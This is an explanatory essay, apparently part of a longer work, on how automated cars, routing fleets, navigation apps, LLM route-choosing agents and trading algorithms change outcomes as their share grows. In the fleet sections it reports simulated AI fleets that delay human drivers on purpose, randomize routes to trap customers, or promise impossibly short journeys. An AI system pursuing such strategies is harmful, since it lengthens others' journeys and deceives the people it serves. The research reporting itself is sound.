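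Suppose that every human driver passes on a change in speed 5% larger than the one they received. A dip of 1 km/h grows to 2.7 km/h after 20 drivers and to almost 19 km/h after 60. A car that passes on only 40% of a dip undoes the growth caused by nearly 19 of these drivers. More generally, if humans multiply a disturbance by g and automated cars multiply it by a smaller factor a, the disturbance dies out in a long line once

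α > ln g / (ln g − ln a).

For g = 1.05 and a = 0.4, the threshold share is about 5%. This estimate is rough because real drivers respond differently to large and small disturbances, but it explains how a few cars can stabilise traffic long before they are common enough to add much capacity by following one another closely.

A car can damp a traffic wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic ahead instead of copying each change in speed. If the car in front alternates between 4 metres a second for ten seconds and 10 metres a second for ten seconds, a follower can hold a steady 7. The gap between them then grows and shrinks by 30 metres, so the follower must let it open without speeding up to close it. The drivers behind are then following a car at constant speed, so they have no wave to pass on.

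### One controlled car on a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They asked the drivers to follow safely but catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Waves appeared within one to three minutes in all three runs. One car then began to control its speed to damp the waves.

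In run A, a program held that car at a target speed chosen by an observer, and slowed it only when the gap became too small. In run B, a trained human driver did the same by watching the speedometer. In run C, a program calculated the target by averaging the car's speed over 38 seconds, roughly one lap. The table compares the period with a wave and no control to the best period with control.

| Run | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Throughput |
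|---|---|---|---|
| A: program, target set by observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| B: trained human driver | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| C: program, target set by itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The controlled car's effect on traffic depended on its target speed. In run A, traffic was smoothest with a target of 7.5 metres a second. At 8 metres a second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it caught up with the car ahead and had to brake, and the wave came back.

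The evidence for smoother traffic is strong, because variation fell in every run and a wave returned in both runs where the researchers ended control. The evidence for higher throughput is much weaker. Throughput in run A was 2,085 cars an hour in the best period under control, but 2,133 after control ended. Drivers may have learned to keep up better as the run went on. There were only three runs, and none continued without control for comparison.

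Stop-and-go waves are in some ways easier to smooth out on a ring road than on a motorway. The controlled car meets the same wave on every lap, and no one can change lanes into the gap it leaves ahead. On a motorway, new waves keep arriving from ahead.

### The Nashville motorway test

In November 2022, researchers tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. Over five days, they sent 100 partly automated Nissan, General Motors and Toyota cars into the morning rush hour, with more than 150 trained drivers (Piccoli, 2023, *Control of multi-agent systems*). Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic. Piccoli reported only preliminary evidence that the fleet as a whole had an effect.

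*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes how one of the cars, a Toyota RAV4, drove through a single wave in one of the road's four lanes. The car's program calculated three accelerations, one to avoid a collision, one to approach a target speed and one to respond smoothly to the car ahead, and used the lowest. In the 400 metres behind the car, the variance of speed was 52% lower than in the 1,400 metres in front of it. The wave continued undisturbed two lanes away.

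Stern and colleagues measured the ring results in standard deviation, the square root of variance. By that measure, the reduction was 31% on the motorway, compared with 50% to 81% on the ring. The motorway effect also faded with distance. The reduction in variance was still 52% for cars up to 600 metres behind, but it was 22% for cars up to 1,000 metres behind and had disappeared at 1,400 metres.

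If each car in slow traffic takes up about 20 metres of lane, 600 metres hold 30 cars. Keeping traffic smooth would then take one controlled car in about 30, or 3%, as long as the controlled cars were spread evenly along every lane. The team had expected a share of 1% to 3% in the test. But a test of one car in one wave can't establish how well this works. Traffic behind the car might have differed from traffic in front for other reasons, and measuring one car can't show whether the effects of several add up.

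### Cruise control that makes waves worse

Adaptive cruise control already on the market can be string unstable, meaning that a change in speed grows as it passes back along a line of cars. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) measured how a 2015 luxury electric car followed another vehicle, and fitted one model to its behaviour at the shortest following setting and another at the longest. Both models were string unstable, although moderately long lines of such cars still damped some disturbances. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (Ard, Dollar and colleagues, 2019) reports that tests have found several commercial systems to be string unstable.

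These systems react to the car directly ahead, often with a delay, while a human driver can see brake lights further up the road. If each car using one enlarges a disturbance by 10%, instead of the 5% assumed for human drivers, a line of 20 such cars multiplies it by 6.7 instead of 2.7. Each increase in their share of traffic would then make the waves worse. The RAV4 on Interstate 24 used the sensor measurements from its standard cruise control, so avoiding this may depend more on changing the software than the hardware.

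### Speed, order and the kind of automated car

Simulations from 2026 differ on how traffic changes as the AI share grows. In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026) trained a car-following program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for safety, comfort, efficiency and saving fuel. They mixed it with simulated human drivers and gave both a time gap of 1.5 seconds. Road capacity rose by 0.8% at an AI share of 25%, 1.1% at 50%, 2.3% at 75% and 7.5% at 100%.

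More than two thirds of the gain came as the automated share rose from 75% to 100%. This is even later than the α² rule implies, since the rule would give a gain of about 4% at a share of 75%. The time gap mattered more than the share. When all the cars were automated, capacity was 1,773 cars an hour if 60% of them kept a 1-second gap and the rest longer ones, but 1,508 if 60% kept a 2-second gap and the rest shorter ones.

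*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) bases its simulated drivers on recordings of real automated and human-driven cars. At 20 and 30 metres a second, the automated cars kept shorter headways than humans, so flow increased with their share. At 10 metres a second (36 km/h), they kept longer headways and flow fell. Flow was lowest at intermediate shares, because automated cars left especially long headways behind human drivers. Grouping the automated cars together reduced this loss.

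But grouping automated cars together also made stop-and-go waves worse. Lyu and colleagues calculated how much a disturbance grew along a line of 100 cars. In the most unstable mixtures, which had many automated cars close together, disturbances in the worst 5% of simulated lines grew at least about 3.5-fold at 10 metres a second and 1.4-fold at 20, but hardly at all at 30. A 3.5-fold increase over 100 cars averages only 1.3% per car, which a test with a few cars could easily miss. Short tests could also miss the disturbances, because their periods were about a minute or more.

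Automated cars of this kind would therefore help least in the slow, crowded traffic where extra capacity is most useful. Once the simulated road was over capacity, traffic made up entirely of automated cars had the lowest flow at all three speed settings. Longer gaps would reduce capacity further and might not stop the waves, so Lyu and colleagues recommend improving how the cars respond to changes in speed. The speed comparison is uncertain because the recordings of fast automated cars came mostly from motorways, which differ from other roads in more than speed. The simulations also leave out lane changes.

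Even at a fixed speed and share of automated cars, the order of the cars can greatly affect how steadily traffic flows. Jiang and Ahn (2026), in *Stochastic and Dynamic Fundamental Diagram for Mixed Traffic*, simulated ten automated and ten human-driven cars following a car that kept speeding up and slowing down. They measured how far the traffic's flow and density strayed from their average. The figure was 105 with the automated cars in front, 87 in random order and 74 with the human drivers in front. It fell from 104 when all the cars had human drivers to 72 when all were automated. Reordering the mixed traffic therefore changed the figure about as much as automating every car.

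In this model, human drivers react more strongly to large swings in speed, while automated cars respond in much the same way to swings of any size. The automated cars helped most when they were behind the human drivers and could damp the waves those drivers had produced. This result depends partly on measuring a short line of cars, since on a long road every group of automated cars has more human drivers behind it.

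Jiang and Ahn found that a higher AI share generally damped the swings, while Lyu and colleagues found that it often amplified them. The results probably differ because the two studies simulated different cars. Lyu and colleagues note that studies of connected cars or of controllers designed for stability tend to report improvements, while studies of commercial systems often report long headways, delayed responses and growing waves. A forecast based on the AI share alone therefore omits how the cars respond to traffic, which is the most important fact about them.

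### Why copying human drivers doesn't help here

The drivers on the ring closed gaps whenever they could, as many people do in rush hour. An automated car that copied them would have passed on the wave too. The car that helped let a gap open and held its speed. A trained person could also do this, so the benefit came from the way of driving, and automation mainly makes it easier to drive this way for hours.

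Driving steadily is a leading policy that works even at a very low share, because nobody else has to adopt it. Drivers in a queue respond to the speed of the car ahead whatever the reason for it, so those behind a steady car drive more smoothly without knowing that anything has changed. A convention at a junction, by contrast, helps only if both drivers follow it.

An extra 30 metres in front delays the steady car's passengers by about four seconds at 7 metres a second, however long the journey, and they save fuel. Each driver who cuts into the gap delays them by roughly another two seconds. These delays are small for one car, but a fleet that leaves large gaps might lead to many more of the cut-ins that reduce capacity in Song's model. A useful car therefore needs to keep its extra gap small enough that few drivers want to move into it.

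Automated cars could change their driving as they become more common. Ard and colleagues designed a controller with two modes: it predicts the movements of the car ahead when following a human driver, and uses the plans that car sends when following a connected one. The second mode becomes more useful relative to the first as the share of automated cars grows. In their simulations, automated cars with conventional engines were 10% to 20% more energy-efficient than human drivers, and the humans around them became up to 10% more efficient too.

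When automated cars are rare, each does the most good by driving more steadily than people do. The usual proposal for AI agents, to copy humans while in the minority and set new norms once in the majority, is therefore wrong about the early stage in this case. Following one another closely becomes worthwhile as automated cars become more common, but in slow traffic only if they no longer amplify one another's changes in speed.

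## Choosing routes when many drivers share one adviser

Steady driving helps the drivers behind even if they don't notice, but taking a different route may help nobody, because other drivers react. When an automated fleet leaves a busy road, traffic there speeds up, and drivers who had been avoiding it come back.

Game theorists study route choice with congestion games, in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and how well each resource serves them depends on how many choose it. Wardrop introduced these games in 1952 as a model of road traffic (*The Network Improvement Problem for Equilibrium Routing*, 2013).

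### Selfish drivers and the best split

Suppose everyone travels between the same two places. Road A takes a hours when a fraction a of the traffic uses it, and Road B takes b + 0.5 hours when the remaining fraction b uses it.

Drivers who each want the faster road keep switching until both roads take the same time. This happens when a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, and every trip then takes 0.75 hours. Traffic researchers call this Nash equilibrium the user equilibrium.

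The average travel time is

a² + b(b + 0.5),

which is lowest when a = 0.625 and b = 0.375. At this split, the system optimum, the average is 0.719 hours. Selfish drivers miss it because they ignore the delay they cause others. An extra car on Road A spends a hours there and also slows everyone else on the road, which adds another a hours in total. Its full cost is therefore 2a, compared with 2b + 0.5 on Road B. At the user equilibrium, the full costs are 1.5 hours and 1 hour, although the driver would spend 0.75 hours on either road.

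The price of anarchy, Papadimitriou's measure of how much worse selfish choices are than the best ones, is 0.75 divided by 0.719, or about 1.04. A toll can remove the loss by charging drivers for the delay they cause. Here the toll would have to make Road A more expensive than Road B by the value of 15 minutes of a driver's time.

Now suppose there is no toll, but an operator controls a share α of the cars. The operator sends its cars to Road B until that road has its ideal 37.5% of the traffic, and sends any remaining cars it controls to Road A.

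| Controlled share | Traffic on Road B | Controlled cars (hours) | Humans (hours) | Everyone (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.800 | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.719 |
| 60% | 37.5% | 0.781 | 0.625 | 0.719 |
| 90% | 37.5% | 0.729 | 0.625 | 0.719 |

Controlling less than 25% of the cars does not change the average travel time. Each controlled car that moves to Road B makes Road A slightly faster, so a human driver on Road B switches to Road A. At 25%, no human drivers are left on Road B. Above that share, each extra controlled car reduces the average travel time, which is lowest at 37.5%.

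At that point the controlled cars take 0.875 hours, a sixth longer than before, while human drivers take 0.625 hours, a sixth less. If the operator controls more cars than it needs on Road B, they can take turns using it. But the controlled cars' average time falls below the original 0.75 hours only when they make up more than 75% of the traffic. Even then, any user could save time by leaving the scheme and always taking Road A.

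### How many drivers a city would have to steer

Stackelberg routing generalises this example. An operator first assigns routes to the drivers it controls, knowing that everyone else will then choose selfishly. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) calculates how many drivers must comply for the network to reach its optimum. At the optimum, selfish drivers can use only routes that are both the fastest available and among those that add the least total delay. The method finds the largest amount of traffic that can use such routes, and the operator must direct the rest. In the two-road example, only Road A qualifies, so at most 62.5% of drivers can be selfish.

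| Network | Compliant share needed | Travel time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 13% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 20% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 20% | 1.8% |
| Chicago (simplified) | 27% | 2.3% |
| Philadelphia | 50% | 3.4% |
| Chicago (regional) | 53% | 5.1% |

The larger networks needed a larger share, apparently because their optimum uses many more routes, few of which are also the fastest. The savings are modest, even though no routing could achieve more in these models. The shares are minimums because the method selects which trips can be routed selfishly. If the compliant drivers were selected at random, some journeys might have too few of them, and the city would need more compliant drivers overall. When there are too few to reach the optimum, finding the best routes for them is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently for every network.

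*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) models a stretch of motorway where cars joining and leaving cross each other's paths, and drivers going straight on can either stay in the outer lane or move over. When the human drivers are selfish, raising the share of controlled cars leaves the total delay unchanged over wide ranges and reduces it only at certain thresholds. A city might therefore see no benefit for a long time and conclude that steering doesn't work.

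Drivers may also stop following advice that makes them late. In the two-road example, if users take Road B only 80% of the time they are told to, and Road A otherwise, the operator needs 47% of the traffic instead of 37.5% to reach the optimum. Brown, Nadendla and Das (2024), in *TASR*, simulated drivers whose trust falls whenever the advised route is slower than their own choice would have been. Their method offers the faster routes to people who trust it less and gives the remaining routes to people who always comply. Compared with most established methods, it reduced congestion without losing much trust, but the most loyal users may get the slowest routes.

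Some evidence from real roads suggests that steering can work at a small scale. In a Google Research experiment in ten large American cities, Google Maps guided trips away from chosen stretches of road by recommending alternatives with similar travel times. Redirecting a small fraction of trips measurably improved speeds across the city. In the two-road model, other drivers would have cancelled this gain by filling the emptier road. Real drivers often keep to familiar routes and may not notice a small improvement, which could explain why the benefit lasted. The redirected drivers also lost little time, so they had less reason to ignore the advice than the controlled drivers on Road B.

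### What a fleet gains from its size

A company that wants the shortest travel times for its own passengers has no reason to protect other drivers. But unlike a single driver, it does care about the delays its cars cause one another.

Suppose a fleet already supplies all the traffic on Road B, 25% of the total, and moves one more car there from Road A. Both roads take 0.75 hours, so that car loses nothing. The fleet's cars on Road B slow down slightly and its cars on Road A speed up. The fleet therefore gains if it has more cars on Road A than on Road B, which means more than half of all traffic. Above one half, the fleet does best when Road B carries

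(0.5 + α)/4

of the traffic. At a share of 80%, the fleet averages 0.736 hours and humans 0.675. The traffic reaches the system optimum only when the fleet has all the cars.

These results assume people always find the faster road. If they don't, even a small fleet can gain. Suppose people split 70:30 between the roads out of habit. Road A then takes 0.7 hours and Road B 0.8, for an average of 0.73. If 5% of the cars on each road join a fleet that sends them all to Road A, the fleet's cars take 0.715 hours, and the other drivers' average rises to 0.736. Habit had happened to keep traffic close to the optimum, and the fleet moves it further away.

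*Social impact of CAVs* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 drivers who chose between two routes every day. After 200 days, a fleet of self-driving cars that could predict the human drivers' choices replaced some of those drivers. A small selfish fleet shortened its own travel time and lengthened the humans', while a large one shortened both, and the humans' by more. Drivers who were better at choosing the faster route were harder for the fleet to exploit.

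A fleet need not be selfish. Jamróz and Kucharski (2025), in *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games. Part I*, describe its aim as minimising

λ₁ × (humans' total time) + λ₂ × (fleet's total time).

A selfish fleet has λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 1, so it considers only its own travel time. A social fleet gives human drivers' travel time and its own a weight of 1 each. A malicious fleet has λ₁ = −1 and λ₂ = 0, so it tries to delay human drivers regardless of its own travel time. In the 2024 simulation, large malicious fleets made traffic swing between the routes and increased travel times for all drivers, including their own.

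A company might still choose something similar if it cared more about gaining customers than shortening journeys. Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling (2025), in *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos*, model drivers who can switch each day between driving themselves and joining a fleet. If all the drivers feel the same about automated driving, the fleet can often win everybody by copying the routes humans would have chosen, but if some dislike it, the fleet may need to make independent driving worse.

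Suppose that each of two identical roads takes 5(1 + 4x²) minutes to drive when it carries a fraction x of the traffic. If traffic splits evenly, everyone's trip takes 10 minutes. A fifth of drivers dislike automated driving so much that each minute of it feels like 1.5 minutes, so they drive themselves. For everyone else, a minute in an automated car feels like 0.6 minutes.

Now suppose everyone has joined the fleet. Each morning it picks a road at random, sends 30% of the traffic there and 70% to the other. The quiet road takes 6.8 minutes and the busy one 14.8. Anyone who left the fleet couldn't know which was which and would average 10.8 minutes. The reluctant drivers always get the quiet road, which feels like 10.2 minutes to them, so they stay. The others would stay even if they always got the busy road, because it feels like 8.9 minutes to them. The fleet therefore keeps every driver,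 although the average journey has risen from 10 minutes to 12.4.

In *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient*, Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026) tested random routing in simulations with 200 drivers. A single fleet attracted more drivers by routing randomly than by aiming for the system optimum, but the results were mixed when two fleets competed. Fleets also gained by promising impossibly short journeys, and with random routing this advantage lasted even after customers had experienced the real travel times. As a remedy, the researchers proposed rewarding companies partly for reducing everybody's average travel time, which made random routing less attractive.

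These simulations describe a future market in which every car can drive itself and a fleet's income depends on how many users it has. They show what such a payment rule could encourage, but they aren't evidence that any company routes cars this way. Jamróz and Kucharski prove that a city could work out a fleet's routes from total traffic counts if the fleet weights its own travel time more heavily than other people's. But the city would have to know the fleet's size and objective, which a company that wanted to hide its strategy would be unlikely to disclose.

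### When more people follow live advice

Drivers who use the same navigation app react to the same information, so they can act somewhat like a fleet even though the app controls no cars. This helps even out traffic when few drivers use the app, but as use grows, too many of them react at once.

In the earlier example of two identical roads that take between 20 and 100 minutes, drivers without the app split 60:40 between Road A and Road B. The app shows its users which road was less crowded yesterday, and they all take that road.

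| App users | Traffic on Road A | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 61.6 |
| 10% | 54% | 60.3 |
| 16.7% | 50% | 60.0 |
| 30% | 42% and 72% on alternate days | 64.4 |
| 50% | 30% and 80% on alternate days | 70.4 |
| 100% | 0% and 100% on alternate days | 100.0 |

When up to one sixth of drivers use the app, they fill some of the spare room on Road B. Above that share they overfill it, the app recommends Road A the next day, and they all move back. When half of drivers use the app, they average 80 minutes, while those who ignore it average 61.

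*Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes an early traffic simulation with the same problem, in which repeatedly moving trips to the faster of two similar routes made traffic swing between them. The researchers reduced the swings by distorting each traveller's view of travel times by up to 30% either way and by rerouting fewer trips at a time. In *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks*, Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) showed mathematically that general use of routing apps can produce such swings within a day. Their remedy was to regulate how quickly drivers react to congestion.

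In simulations that use advice from real navigation services, the benefits also depend on uptake. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combined GPS records of journeys with routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. As more drivers followed the advice, traffic concentrated on fewer roads. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions at low uptake, but as uptake rose, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase. The effect of further uptake therefore can't be inferred from an average benefit measured at today's uptake, such as the 6.5% cut in travel time that a Google simulation found in Salt Lake City.

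Even steady advice can increase travel times. In the example where habit split people 70:30, an app that found everybody the fastest road would move them to 75:25 and raise the average from 0.73 hours to 0.75. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) describes another problem, which arises when the faster road has a limited capacity. Suppose a short road can take 1,000 cars an hour, a long one can take 1,500, and 2,000 cars arrive each hour. If 30% choose the short road, everyone gets through. If half of the drivers follow an app that keeps recommending the short road, and 30% of the others still choose it, 1,300 cars an hour try to enter it. The queue grows by 300 cars an hour while the long road is half empty. In the model, the app's travel times leave out the wait at the entrance, so an app that included it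 might cause a smaller queue.

### A warning that kept a road empty

An adviser could try to prevent overcrowding by telling users that others will see the same advice. Ezaki and colleagues found that this can make things much worse when the users are AI agents.

In the main experiment, 50 agents spent 60 rounds choosing between the two roads, which each took 20 to 100 minutes. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini. The agents knew the rules and their own results from the past five days, and were told to consider how others might react. The researchers varied only the daily traffic message.

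| Daily message | Average time (minutes) | Agents changing road each day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 | 66% |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 | 71% |
| The same, with a warning that many others may switch to it | 95 | 7% |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, as the app users do at 100% uptake. A message naming the emptier road brought the traffic close to balance. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning, about 96% of agents stayed on the same crowded road because they expected others to fill the empty one.

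With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any agent on the crowded road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching. But in groups of 20 with the warning, the few agents that reached the empty road always went back the next day, and agents on the crowded road almost always stayed. The researchers continued the game to round 100, and all ten groups of 50 were still stuck.

The warning's effect depended on the model and on how much it reasoned before answering. The table gives average times over five runs with 50 agents.

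| Model and setting | Without warning (minutes) | With warning (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 67 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 | 78 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 | 83 |

Reasoning helped the older GPT model but hurt the newer one, GPT-6 Luna. At its default setting of medium reasoning, Luna avoided the emptier road even without a warning, usually explaining that other drivers would switch to it. This argument was sensible for each agent but failed because nearly all of them made it. A more capable model won't necessarily solve the problem.

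In groups of 20 agents, warning 5 or 10 of them worked better than warning all or none. The agents that weren't warned received yesterday's travel times instead. The average travel time was 71 minutes with no warnings, 65 with 5 agents warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20. Agents that saw yesterday's times took the emptier road about 70% of the time, which is slightly too often, while warned agents took it only about 4% of the time. Warning about 30% of the agents therefore splits traffic evenly between the roads. The best fraction to warn depends on how strongly each group reacts, so it could change with a new model.

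The agents' route choices depended more on the current message than on their habits. When the researchers replaced the warning with yesterday's travel times, at least 96% of agents switched to the empty road and immediately crowded it, and traffic took several rounds to settle. An operator that corrects bad advice for everyone at once may therefore cause another jam before traffic improves.

### People and agents on the same roads

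People handled the same game much better. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 participants in twelve all-human groups of 20. The groups averaged 62 minutes, with or without the warning, which is what 20 people tossing coins would average. Most participants kept their own tendency to take or avoid the emptier road throughout the game, so they weren't choosing at random. These differences between people may have kept the traffic balanced, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

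In the 24 mixed groups, people took the emptier road more often as the number of agents grew.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People taking the emptier road | People's time (minutes) | Agents' time (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 | 83% | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 | 91% | 44 | 80 | 71 |

With 5 agents, people offset the agents' crowding by using the other road more, much as humans cancel out a small controlled share in the two-road example. With 10 agents, people could have offset the crowding completely, but some stayed on the crowded road. With 15 agents, the five people could no longer offset it. If all the agents take one road and all the people take the other, the agents' journeys last 80 minutes and the people's last 40, close to the observed averages. The people gained because the agents kept making the same mistake.

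People learned to take the emptier road even though they guessed the AI share poorly. In the groups with 15 agents, the fraction of people on the emptier road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten. People in mixed groups changed road 73% of the time after a slow journey, compared with 22% after a fast one. Switching after slow journeys was enough to find the emptier road, and an agent that did the same would have found it too, as long as the other agents didn't all switch with it.

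Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The game had two identical roads and immediate feedback, and the instructions encouraged the agents, but not the people, to think about others' reactions. No group combined different models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture would spread out better. The groups that needed more people filled first, so people who arrived early were more likely to play with few agents. The researchers also completed some groups after seeing earlier results. Their main significance test, with p = 0.004, treats eight sets of groups as independent. When the researchers allowed for sets that shared recruitment times, the smallest p-value the test could give was 0.06 or 0.25, depending on how they combined the sets. Still, every group with 15 agents was more unbalanced than every group with fewer, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, though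 its size on real roads is unknown.

### When to vary the advice

An adviser with few users can safely send them all to the emptier road. Once it has enough users to fill that road, it should send only some of them. In the app example, the limit is one sixth of all drivers. If half of drivers use the app, it can still balance the roads by telling one user in three about the emptier road and letting the others take their usual routes.

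AI agents that choose for themselves can get the same result by tossing a coin for more of their choices as their share grows, as in the minority game. Agents that don't know their share could start with an even chance of taking each route and slowly adjust those odds based on their results, though they would need to avoid all adjusting at the same time.

Random choices make the average journey slightly longer because they sometimes split drivers unevenly between the roads. If N drivers each toss a fair coin, the average journey in this game takes 60 + 40/N minutes, which is 62 minutes for 20 drivers and 60.04 for 1,000. An operator with a small fleet may therefore prefer to assign an exact number of drivers to each road and rotate the drivers between roads. In a large crowd, separate coin tosses do almost as well, and competing companies can use them without exchanging data.

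Each car needs its own coin toss to choose a road. If a whole fleet follows a single toss, it uses both roads equally over a month but crowds one of them every day. This is how the market-share fleets cause unpredictable delays, and separate tosses make traffic more predictable. Trading programs that all act on one signal can have the same problem. Asking a language model to be unpredictable may not be enough, since Chong and colleagues' agents mostly ignored the private random numbers they received. Having ordinary software draw the number and choose the road is safer.

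Agents can also avoid swings by copying people. If they split 60:40 as people do, the average stays at 61.6 minutes whatever their share. But this leaves the spare room on the emptier road unused, and it requires agents to copy the whole spread of people's choices. If every agent copied the most common choice, they would all take the busier road. While agents are few, they do better by taking the emptier road. They need to vary their choices once their share reaches a threshold that depends on the roads, which in this example is well below a majority.

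When one road is slower, the right mix also depends on whom the adviser serves. In the example with Roads A and B, an adviser that serves each user should send a quarter of its users to Road B, so that nobody could do better by ignoring it. A city would prefer 37.5% of all traffic on Road B, but those drivers would then take 15 minutes longer than drivers on Road A. If everybody takes part and drivers take turns using Road B, everyone's average trip gets shorter. If only half of drivers take part, the participants average 0.81 hours instead of the original 0.75 while other drivers' trips get shorter, so the city would have to compensate the participants.

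## Trading and pricing algorithms as their market share grows

Buying underpriced shares raises their price, so the bargain shrinks as more traders find it, much as an emptier road fills up as more drivers choose it. Shops that set their prices by algorithm can instead earn more when their rivals do the same, at their customers' expense.

### Why a crowded strategy earns less

Suppose a company's shares are worth 2% more than their price, and every $10 million of buying raises the price by 0.1%. If the traders who notice invest $50 million between them and all pay the resulting price, they earn 1.5%, or $0.75 million. If they invest $100 million, they earn 1%, or $1 million, and at $200 million there is no profit left. A single fund would stop at $100 million, where its profit is highest. Two rival funds would invest about $67 million each and make $0.89 million between them, because each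 ignores how its buying reduces the other's profit. Ten funds would invest $182 million in total and make $0.33 million between them.

AI agents that work for different owners would compete in the same way, even if they were all copies of one model. The traders' loss benefits everyone else, because the price ends up closer to what the shares are worth. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) calls the effect of trades on prices "market impact" and explains that it limits how much money any one strategy can support.

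Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, treat trading strategies like species and the money invested in each like the size of its population. Their simulated market has one stock and three groups of traders. Value investors buy when the price is below their estimate of the stock's value, trend followers buy when the price has been rising, and noise traders buy and sell largely at random. When the noise traders' wealth was held constant, value investors and trend followers each earned less as their own share of the wealth grew. Value investors earned more when noise traders were richer, so AI agents that trade on value would reduce their own profits if they replaced people who trade at random.

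If profits are reinvested, money tends on average to flow towards a point where all three groups earn about 2.05% a year, almost the same as the 2% from holding the stock. But chance affects returns so much that the market often strays far from this point, even after 200 simulated years. Scholl and colleagues estimate that if a strategy's return for its risk were 20% better than the American stock market's, it would take about 400 years to confirm statistically that the strategy was better. In the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, people found the emptier road just by switching after slow journeys. A trading agent can't rely on its own results in this way, because a strategy may become crowded long before the crowding is clear from its returns.

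*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) uses the replicator dynamics to show how a trading strategy's advantage could instead grow as more traders adopt it. The model divides traders into disciplined and impulsive ones. Normally the disciplined traders' advantage shrinks as they spread, and in one example the mix settles when they make up 37.5% of the market. But if each type mainly makes trading harder for the other, 37.5% becomes a tipping point, and the market ends up with only one type. Zhang suggests that many traders using similar data and models could cause this reversal, but doesn't test the idea on market data.

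### Three days in August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer had unprecedented losses, though the stock market as a whole moved little on the first two days of these losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, studied the episode by simulating a simple strategy of the same general type. Every day the strategy buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best, meaning it sells borrowed shares to profit if their price falls.

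Before trading costs, this strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, 0.44% in 2000 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Growing competition probably accounts for part of the decline. But trading technology also changed and share prices became less volatile, so the figures don't isolate the effect of crowding.

Funds made up for the smaller returns by borrowing more. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from 7 to 9 August and gained 5.92% on the 10th, so an investor who kept their positions and had no extra borrowing would have had an ordinary week. A fund that borrowed enough to multiply its returns by four would have lost about 27% in three days. Many funds reduced their positions during those days and so missed part of the recovery.

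Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund sold its positions in a hurry, perhaps because it needed cash after losses elsewhere. Its trades moved prices against everyone with similar positions, and some of those funds then sold too. They had no access to the funds' records and call this explanation tentative. Their later study, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), adds that firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell temporarily stopped doing so, starting on 8 August.

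The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when a crisis in bond markets hit other hedge funds. By 2007 it seems to have carried a new risk because so many others held similar positions, and its past returns gave no warning of this.

### Errors that don't average out

The funds of 2007 held similar positions because they used similar methods. AI agents with the same model, training or information can also make similar mistakes, and adding more of these agents doesn't correct those mistakes.

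Suppose that each of N agents estimates what a share is worth. Each one's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ, so their covariance is ρσ². The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N². There are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, so it equals

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

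As N grows, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ² stays the same. The table gives the variance of the average error as a percentage of the variance of one agent's error.

| Agents | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.5, ten thousand agents together are only as accurate as two independent ones. More generally, a very large group is as accurate as 1/ρ independent agents, where ρ is the correlation.

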